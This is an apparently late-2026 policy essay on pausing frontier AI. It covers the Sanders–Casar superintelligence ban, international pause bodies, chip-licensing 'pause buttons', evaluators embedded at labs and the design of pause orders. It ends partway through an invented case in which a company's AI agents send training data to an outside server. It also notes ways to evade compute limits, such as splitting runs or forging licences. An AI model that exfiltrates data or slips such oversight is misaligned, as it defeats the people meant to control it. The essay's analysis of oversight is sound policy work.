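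Some voters surely had AI in mind. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so the result can't distinguish fear of superintelligence from anger about electricity bills.

Residents of Urbana, Ohio, cannot vote on a training run in Texas, but they can vote on whether a company builds a data centre near their homes, and 76 per cent of those who voted chose a ban. For many people a local ballot was their only direct say over any part of the AI industry, so they may have used it to express worries that a zoning rule can't address. Even so, the vote is much better evidence of what they want in their town than of what they want Congress to do about frontier models. Giella (2026) reports in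 *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders called the year's results "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The results were clear about data centres, but none of the measures was about superintelligence.

The votes may not slow AI much either. Companies can build in other towns, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable because they will face fewer new competitors. If so, limits that voters meant as a rebuke to the industry could help the companies that already own the most computers.

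Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group cited by Mother Jones, and lost nearly everywhere. These results somewhat ease the worry about lobbying, though lobbyists are easier to beat on a simple question about a building than on the details of a federal statute.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists. Advanced AI development would stop until the department was running and had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get the department's approval before releasing them. Superintelligence would be permanently illegal. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and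 a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say current models already meet that definition. By 23 September the sponsors were describing it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

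However, the bill covers much more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that it also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive people and to help design biological weapons.

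Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, and the sponsors' press release supports this objection. It warned that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Because the bill bans possession, a company could break the law just by keeping such a model on its servers. The criminal penalties also apply to people who acted recklessly without intending to break the law.

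The sponsors could reply that they mean to reach existing systems. If the danger is AI that builds better AI, a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. He also said, correctly, that it wouldn't pause all AI, since a program that finds tumours in scans has none of the listed traits. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect companies to repair their models and nobody to go to prison. But a prosecutor would apply the ban as Congress wrote it, and "could lead to" is very loose wording for a criminal law. People who told Verasight that they favoured a temporary pause also did not endorse a permanent ban on possessing such models.

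The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China to end the AI race, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

The bill will expire with the current Congress in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote. Sanders expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, which would let him hold hearings, but his bill went to the commerce committee. Trump would very probably veto it. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even if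 Congress overrode him, he would nominate the department's head, who could end the pause by quickly writing weak rules.

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. The bill would have to define that term, which the September bill uses once and doesn't define. A narrow definition might miss the next training method, while a broad one could cover any company whose engineers use AI to write code.

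## Could an international body hold the authority?

Even a well-drafted American law against recursive self-improvement would leave a Chinese developer free to attempt it, and perhaps to take the lead. Many supporters of a pause therefore want an international body to order one, or at least to check that everyone complies.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a national pause would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. According to the paper, the US government could impose limits almost immediately and then try to extend them to other countries as early as possible.

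The argument is stronger against the claim that China would overtake the United States than against the claim that it would catch up. After an American developer stopped work, a Chinese developer could keep copying the best American model until its own was about as good. It would then have to make advances of its own. The United States might therefore lose its lead by pausing, but not fall far behind. But China has its own chips and researchers, so a long pause would still need its cooperation.

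### Four possible arrangements

No international body currently has the power to pause AI development. Governments that want to share that power would have to agree on who votes, what triggers a pause, how to check that everyone has stopped, and what happens to a country that hasn't. The table shows how four arrangements might work, based on their closest precedents.

| Arrangement | Who votes | What triggers a halt | Who checks | What follows a breach |
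|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the United States and China | Both governments, and both must agree | A limit written into the agreement | Each country inspects the other | The other country resumes work |
| Treaty with an agency | Member states, through a board | A developer crosses a limit that the members set | The agency's inspectors | Loss of chips, and referral to the UN Security Council |
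| Security Council power | Fifteen states, five of them with a veto | The council finds a threat to peace | Inspectors from another body | Sanctions or, in the extreme, force |
| Body of willing democracies | Its members | A model fails a shared safety standard | Members' own safety institutes | Loss of shared chips or markets |

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures and would cover most frontier developers. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and they inspected each other's bases to verify this. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. With only two parties, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. That is a serious threat to a government that wants the pause to last, but not to one that expects to win the AI race within months.

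The usual model for an international AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It can't order a country to shut down a reactor. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same powers could establish that a developer had crossed a limit, but someone else would have to make the developer stop.

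Belfield wants such an agency to enforce safeguards and share the benefits of AI. He expects it to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, first testing models and later inspecting data centres. Its strength would come from a rule he proposes that only certified countries may import advanced chips.

The Security Council has legal authority that the IAEA lacks, because its decisions bind every member of the UN, including those without a seat on it. But a decision needs nine votes, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it. The council could therefore order a halt in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, but not in the United States or China, where most frontier developers work, unless their governments allowed it. It would be more useful after those two governments had reached an agreement, because it could then extend their terms to every other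 country. The council set a precedent in a 2004 resolution that ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists.

A group of democracies could start without waiting for China, but would achieve little without the United States. The other members have one strong source of leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. However, those machines contain American lasers, so the United States could retaliate, and withholding new machines would not affect the chips that developers already own.

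### What states refused in 1946 and accepted in 1968

In June 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

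The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled later, the reverse of Baruch's plan. It also refused to give up its veto, because it expected the Western countries to outvote it. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Stalin was already building it in 1946 and might have rejected any plan, but Baruch's terms made rejection easy because they required him to open his country to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

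The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Any member can leave with three months' notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) counts 191 member states and describes the treaty and its inspectors as the most successful model for preventing catastrophic misuse of a technology. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

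Most governments have accepted foreign inspectors, and even openly unequal rules, when they got something in return and could withdraw. The great powers have not accepted a body that could punish them against their will. For AI, countries without frontier developers are in roughly the position of those that gave up nuclear weapons in 1968. China is closer to the Soviet Union in 1946, since a halt now would hold it in second place. A pause would be easier to arrange than disarmament in one respect, because the United States and China could stop training on the same day without destroying anything, but the United States would still have the better models.

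The nuclear inspectors' record is also mixed. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the IAEA with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment sites, but an Iranian opposition group in exile had already revealed the main one, at Natanz, in August 2002. The Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme. Inspectors are good at monitoring sites they know about, so inspecting AI would require somebody to know where the chips are.

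### The compute pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose to find the chips and then control them. They call their system a "Compute Pause Button", compute being the processing power that developers use to train and run models. One of them belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, but the paper is fairly frank about the technical problems. The system would work in five steps:

1. **Set a limit.** An international body decides how many calculations a training run may use. The paper mentions 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) as a possible ceiling. Experts would revise the limit as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing.
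2. **Track the chips.** Factories report how many advanced chips they make and who buys them. Each chip has an identity number, and a central database records its owner, its location and its declared use. Cloud companies verify the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of computing.
3. **License them.** Each chip receives a budget of calculations. When it has used them up, it shuts down or slows to a crawl until the authority issues a new licence. To order a pause, the authority stops renewing licences. This works even for chips with no internet connection, because the licence can arrive on a physical device.
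4. **Inspect.** Auditors compare the chips' records with what they find in data centres, sometimes on surprise visits. Members can also request an inspection of a site they suspect, as they can under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.
5. **Punish.** Governments fine violators, seize their chips, or cut them off from the suppliers they need to make or maintain more.

For an international authority to enforce a pause by limiting calculations, the limit has to separate dangerous work from ordinary work. Belfield estimates that training the 2023 model GPT-4 took about twice 10²⁵ calculations, so today's developers passed the 10²⁵ ceiling long ago. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention a threshold for the speed of a whole computing cluster, 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster at that speed could complete a training run of 10²⁵ calculations in about 28 hours. The same chips may spend the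 rest of the month using calculations to answer customers' questions. If the authority allows enough calculations for a month of customer service, it also allows enough for many forbidden training runs, but a lower allowance would shut down products that the pause was supposed to leave alone.

One solution is to control what chips are used for, as well as how much computing they do. Lifland and colleagues suggest that, during a temporary pause, companies could be required to use all their computing to serve outside customers, with auditors inside each company to check. That would be a good rule for a country that can send auditors into its own companies, but China might not admit American auditors, and the United States might not admit Chinese ones.

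Another option is to seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors every instruction. This processor could prove that the chip had complied with the rules without revealing a company's secrets. The hardware doesn't exist yet and needs several years of research. A simpler version of the licence, installed through a software update, could be ready within a year, but a well-funded government might be able to forge licences or disable the controls. An authority that had to act in 2027 would probably have only this weaker version.

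Developers could also divide a large run among many small clusters, each below the limit. Governments could try to prevent this by restricting the connections between chips. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from DeepMind in which chips trained models together using about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

The system also has to cover chips that companies have already bought and chips that China makes for itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American chips they may buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a threat to withhold chips would put pressure on China for several more years.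 After that, the system would need China's consent to cover Chinese chips.

The size of the largest data centres would help inspectors. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and a data centre using that much would be very hard to hide from satellites. He admits that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such large data centres unnecessary.

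### May some countries decide for the rest?

If the United States and China agreed to halt their own developers, each would be restricting only companies under its own laws. India could regret the loss of better models, but it would have no right to them. The two powers would need a much better justification if they also cut off India's chips to keep it from overtaking them. India might reasonably object that the only countries allowed to keep frontier models would be the two that already had them.

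The UN Security Council could hold the authority, since every UN member promised on joining to carry out its decisions. But that promise is old and very general, and India, for example, has no permanent seat on the Council. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November that global institutions, including the UN, still reflect the world of 1945, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. A resolution that stopped Indian developers would be legally binding, but many Indians would doubt its legitimacy.

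A pause would be nearly impossible if every country had a veto, though that arrangement seems fairer. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had just a 2 per cent chance of blocking a justified halt, the chance that at least one would block it would be 98 per cent. The IAEA's board is a reasonable compromise. It reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the whole membership elects the rest by region. On a similar board for AI, countries without frontier developers could help set the limits and choose the inspectors, but no single country could prevent a halt, though each would be free not to join.

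Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't consented to it. Members may still refuse to sell that country chips, because nobody has a right to buy them. For decades nuclear suppliers largely refused to trade with India because it hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 they exempted it without requiring it to join. If chip suppliers made a similar exception for a friendly country, others would have less reason to accept the limits.

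Force is harder to justify than a refusal to trade. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and called it self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A government that believed a foreign training run might kill everyone would also claim self-defence. If it were right and had no other way to stop the run in time, many people would accept the claim. But the evidence about frontier models is so disputed that a general permission to act on such beliefs would let any country bomb a rival's data centre. A treaty could lower this risk by letting a suspicious government demand an inspection first.

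### China's objections and the fear of being locked out

Most of these designs depend on withholding chips as a penalty, and that penalty is Beijing's main complaint. When Xi Jinping met President Biden in November 2024, he criticised American export controls on advanced technology and said that "small yard, high fences" was no policy for a major country, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024). A Chinese negotiator might see a pause enforced by withholding chips as the same American policy under an international name.

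Chinese commentators also say that more restrictions will only push the country's companies to become self-sufficient, Asia Times (2026) reports. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. If they are right, the more the United States uses its chip advantage to hold China back, the less it will later be able to offer China in exchange for inspections. Meanwhile, 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, joined China in AI partnerships at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times.

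Many smaller countries fear that an agreement meant to stop dangerous AI would keep them from having AI at all. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give each country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An agreement could offer access to these pools in return for accepting its limits, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

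The effect on countries that only use AI would depend on the kind of pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues include quotas on chip production among their tools, and quotas would make chips scarcer and more expensive for hospitals and universities as well as for frontier developers. A halt to the largest training runs would hurt these countries much less, as long as existing models stayed on sale.

### Where diplomacy stands

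The United States and China are the two countries whose agreement matters most. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could help after an accident, if one government needed to tell the other that an escaped agent wasn't an attack, but it gives neither government the authority to stop anything. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that it led China by at least a year.

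When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. This extends a 2024 promise by Xi and Biden to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. China's official news agency reported that Xi also spoke of keeping AI in general under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The military agreement doesn't limit what developers may train, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

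Other governments have proposed going further. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for the control of frontier models, asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the IAEA. Enikos' *AI* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer to put the new institution inside the UN but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone.

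The world leaders' call for global oversight of AI doesn't ask for a pause, and an institution that convenes states would leave them to decide what to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call also creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it by then, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not. Trump told the UN that week that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

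France held its own meeting on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call with the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a system for sharing early warnings, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

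The Paris Call comes closer than the others to addressing a halt to AI, because the French presidency says that developers also promised to provide ways of interrupting their models. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the presidency's statement gives no timetable or penalties. The promise also doesn't give any government or international body the authority to make a company interrupt its models.

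In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres proposed something broader, asking UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A secretary-general can propose a framework but can't impose one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He says he will recommend the subject to his successor, whom the UN hasn't yet chosen.

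The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree to a pact he calls the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails, which include the ability to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, openness from developers about risks, and checks by independent experts. The guardrails don't specify who would step in if the developer didn't want to. Burnham admits that waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, so Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block the compact.

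## How could the power to pause be assigned, checked and ended?

Burnham's guardrails don't specify who would step in if a developer refused to stop. Until governments agree on that, each will have to decide for its own companies. Most of the detailed schemes so far are American. They differ over who makes the decision, who pays the decision-makers, what the decision-makers may halt, what evidence they need, and who can appeal.

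### Regulators, standards bodies and limits

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for a regulator modelled on the FAA. Outside testers would examine large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a policy framework published with the essay. On 30 November Amodei proposed extending the blocking power to training and internal use, and added the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one.

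Hassabis supports a standards body that government and industry would run together. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. The three disagree about how much power the government should have. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, prefers limits on what companies do with their computers, at least at first.

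| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could halt | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | A federal agency, perhaps only through the courts | New releases and, in extreme cases, access to released models | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| Amodei, November | The government, with a qualified agency setting thresholds | Training, internal use and release | Mandatory tests, though the wait would apply without any finding of danger |
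| Hassabis | A joint public and private standards body | Access to models it judges too dangerous | Independent tests before release |
| AI Futures Project | The government, with auditors inside each company | At first all improvement in capabilities, later whatever exceeds a limit | Records of computer use and, eventually, estimates of risk |

Under one option in the June framework, the agency could act only on a specific violation, such as an outside evaluator's finding that a released model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger. This would protect developers from another order like the one against Fable, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever picks the evaluator. By default the developer would choose, and could look for a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign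 the best ones at random, and that companies pay them through a common fund. The scheme would be much weaker without these measures, which are only suggestions.

In November Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than the companies. thezvi worries that a company could satisfy a rule about risk reports without taking it seriously.

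The waiting period largely avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to show that a model is dangerous. An official would only have to decide whether it was significantly more capable than earlier models, and which work was exempt as safety research. But the wait might not slow AI very much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It is also less than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the danger. The agency could lengthen the wait, however, and outsiders could use the time to examine the new model before it was used to build its successor.

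Lifland and colleagues would begin with a temporary pause on all improvements. After that, companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so they would gain little by disguising other research as safety, and auditors would not have to judge what counts. An alternative is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

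Lifland and colleagues eventually aim to limit risk itself. Their example is a company allowed to run no more than a 1 per cent risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe each month. Over a year, a company at that limit would run a risk of about 11 per cent, and five such companies would together run a risk of about 45 per cent if their risks were independent. Lifland and colleagues admit that this option depends on subjective estimates, which makes it easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse.

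A standards body could be quicker to set up than a new agency, and its members would understand the technology. But Ramos objects that Hassabis's version would give companies too much influence over how the body operates and who finances it. If companies controlled the budget, they could punish the body for a strict decision without overruling it.

### From evaluator to supervisor

The outside evaluator METR already has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with those of another evaluator,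 Apollo Research, at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
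| What they may publish | Their findings, without Anthropic's approval; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What they may halt | Nothing | Nothing |

METR's terms are the most generous that Anthropic offers. Reuters reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the arrangement.

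OpenAI's other assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Without those messages, evaluators may miss an engineer's casual remark that something looks odd. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to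 speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

But even if evaluators had perfect access, the company would still decide whether to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want to turn the evaluator into a supervisor, paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contributed so that no company could cut off her pay for criticising it. She would take a concern first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. At the end of this process, someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could halt a training run above a published size, the release of a model above a published level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

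The company would still make most of its own decisions. For each important one, it would name an owner and record who challenged the decision beforehand and how the owner answered. The owner could use this record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but would have no such defence after ignoring a warning without giving a reason.

The supervisor would also keep the two clocks, one for building a model and one for checking it. The independent body would define the check before it began, so that nobody could shorten it to meet a release date. Suppose a developer builds a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. After two years the developer has built six models and the team has finished checking three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". They want the company to publish in advance the checks it must complete before taking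 the next step.

A laboratory could publish its record of decisions and its two clocks next week, but giving an outsider the power to stop the laboratory would require a contract and, eventually, a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the record-keeping part of the plan. They have less to gain from the outsider's power to stop a laboratory, the part that would bring the most change.

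### The comparison with banks

Amodei cites bank supervision as a model, as do Rosenbacke and colleagues. Examiners work inside large banks, see confidential accounts, and can go from asking questions to giving orders. Such supervision can begin without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house inspect them and expel any that did not pass. Governments later took over the job.

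The supervision of Credit Suisse shows how such a system can fail. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and repeatedly told it to fix its problems. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA never used its strongest power. In March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend, and FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening. FINMA's weak powers and its failure to use the strongest one may both have contributed, because a bank has less reason to obey a warning if it doubts that an order will follow.

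An AI supervisor's job should be easier than a bank supervisor's in one way. Depositors who hear that a supervisor has acted against their bank may rush to withdraw their money, so the strongest interventions can cause the collapse they are meant to prevent. Pausing a training run for two weeks is much less drastic, and the developer can restart it. But a bank supervisor has decades of experience and agreed measures of a bank's health, and an AI supervisor has neither. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

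Governments can also weaken supervisors without abolishing them. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked US regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and to escalate their criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The same government could limit an AI supervisor in similar ways.

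### A pause that never comes and a pause that never ends

A supervisor can fail to order a pause that people need, or can order one wrongly and keep it going too long. Protecting against one failure often makes the other more likely. If an agency had to win a lawsuit before halting anything, it would order few needless pauses, but a dangerous training run might finish before the trial began.

Criminal law handles a similar problem by requiring different amounts of evidence at different stages. Police can arrest someone on evidence too weak to convict him, but they must soon charge him or let him go. Anthropic suggests a similar approach to imminent catastrophic risks, in which the agency could act at once but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, so under both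 proposals work would resume unless someone acted to prolong the pause.

Letting a pause order expire by default protects developers from an official who forgets about them or doesn't want to admit a mistake. It also gives a developer a reason to stall until the order expires, so the law should allow an extension when a company withholds evidence. Repeated extensions could turn an emergency measure into a permanent ban. A legislature could prevent this by limiting the number of extensions and reserving for itself the decision on any longer pause.

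A pause order should name the run, model or use it stops and give written reasons. The supervisor may have to keep some of the evidence secret, but she can nearly always publish that she has acted and what kind of danger she has found. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have her record decisions not to act, and have someone review them. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether a supervisor who has never stopped anything overlooked dangers or had no reason to act.

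Appeal procedures usually favour the developer. Anthropic proposes a fast appeal for companies, but none for an outsider who thinks the agency should have acted. If the supervisor rejects an evaluator's warning, the evaluator could have a right to a written answer and a second opinion from the independent body. Giving everyone that right would overwhelm the body with requests, so the right might be limited to people with direct evidence.

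Compensation would make appeals more useful, because a claim for money can continue after a ban has ended. The ban on Fable ended before any judge could rule on it. It would be better for the state to pay only when the supervisor had no reasonable grounds at the time, because supervisors would be afraid to order a pause if the state had to pay for every one that turned out to be unnecessary. There is also a case for paying small developers that report a danger in their own models. The US government pays farmers for flocks that it destroys to stop bird flu, partly so that they will report sick birds promptly. Paying a rich company for a danger it created carelessly would be much harder to defend.

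The conditions for restarting have received the least attention. Perez found that none of the laws he surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may run again. He sees the staged return of Anthropic's models in June as a rare example of an orderly restart, though officials and the company worked out the terms during the ban. A law could require the supervisor to state the conditions for restarting when she extends a pause. The developer should be able to meet them itself, for example by finding a fault and passing the test again. The pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years partly because ending it depended on a policy that only the government could write.

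### Can small companies afford it?

David Sacks, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, objects that rules like Amodei's impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Fixed costs don't shrink with the size of the business, so if evaluators, auditors and lawyers cost $50 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion spends 0.1 per cent of its sales on them, and a company with sales of $500 million spends 10 per cent. Sacks adds that the system wouldn't work at all for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

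The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Most of the businesses Sacks has in mind would fall well below those thresholds. His objection is stronger for a company just above them, which would face the full costs with a small fraction of its rivals' income. It might decide to stay small instead, leaving the leading companies with one fewer competitor.

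An exemption also creates a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If dangerous abilities become cheaper to train, a company could build a model that has them and still be exempt. Anthropic suggests that the law may later need a threshold based on what models can do, but that could bring small companies back under the law and revive Sacks's objection.

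Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce the burden with lighter rules for less capable models and supervisors whom small companies could share. They concede that this wouldn't remove the large companies' advantage, and insist that the laboratories must not write the rules. Charging companies for supervision in proportion to their revenue would also help. Small developers would still spend some staff time on supervision, but Sacks's objection would mostly concern how to divide the cost, which is easier to settle than whether to have a supervisor.

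### One case from warning to restart

Suppose a country has combined the best parts of these proposals in a law. An invented company called Harrier is training its next model.

1. **Day 1, the evaluator.** Reading the training logs, she finds that Harrier's agents have been sending data to an outside server. She writes to the head of training, whom the company has named as the person responsible for the run.
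2. **Day 2, the head of training.** He thinks a software tool is set up wrongly, and lets the run continue. He has to record his reasons under his own name.
3. **Day 4, Harrier's board.** The evaluator takes her concern to the directors. They want two weeks to investigate and don't stop the run.
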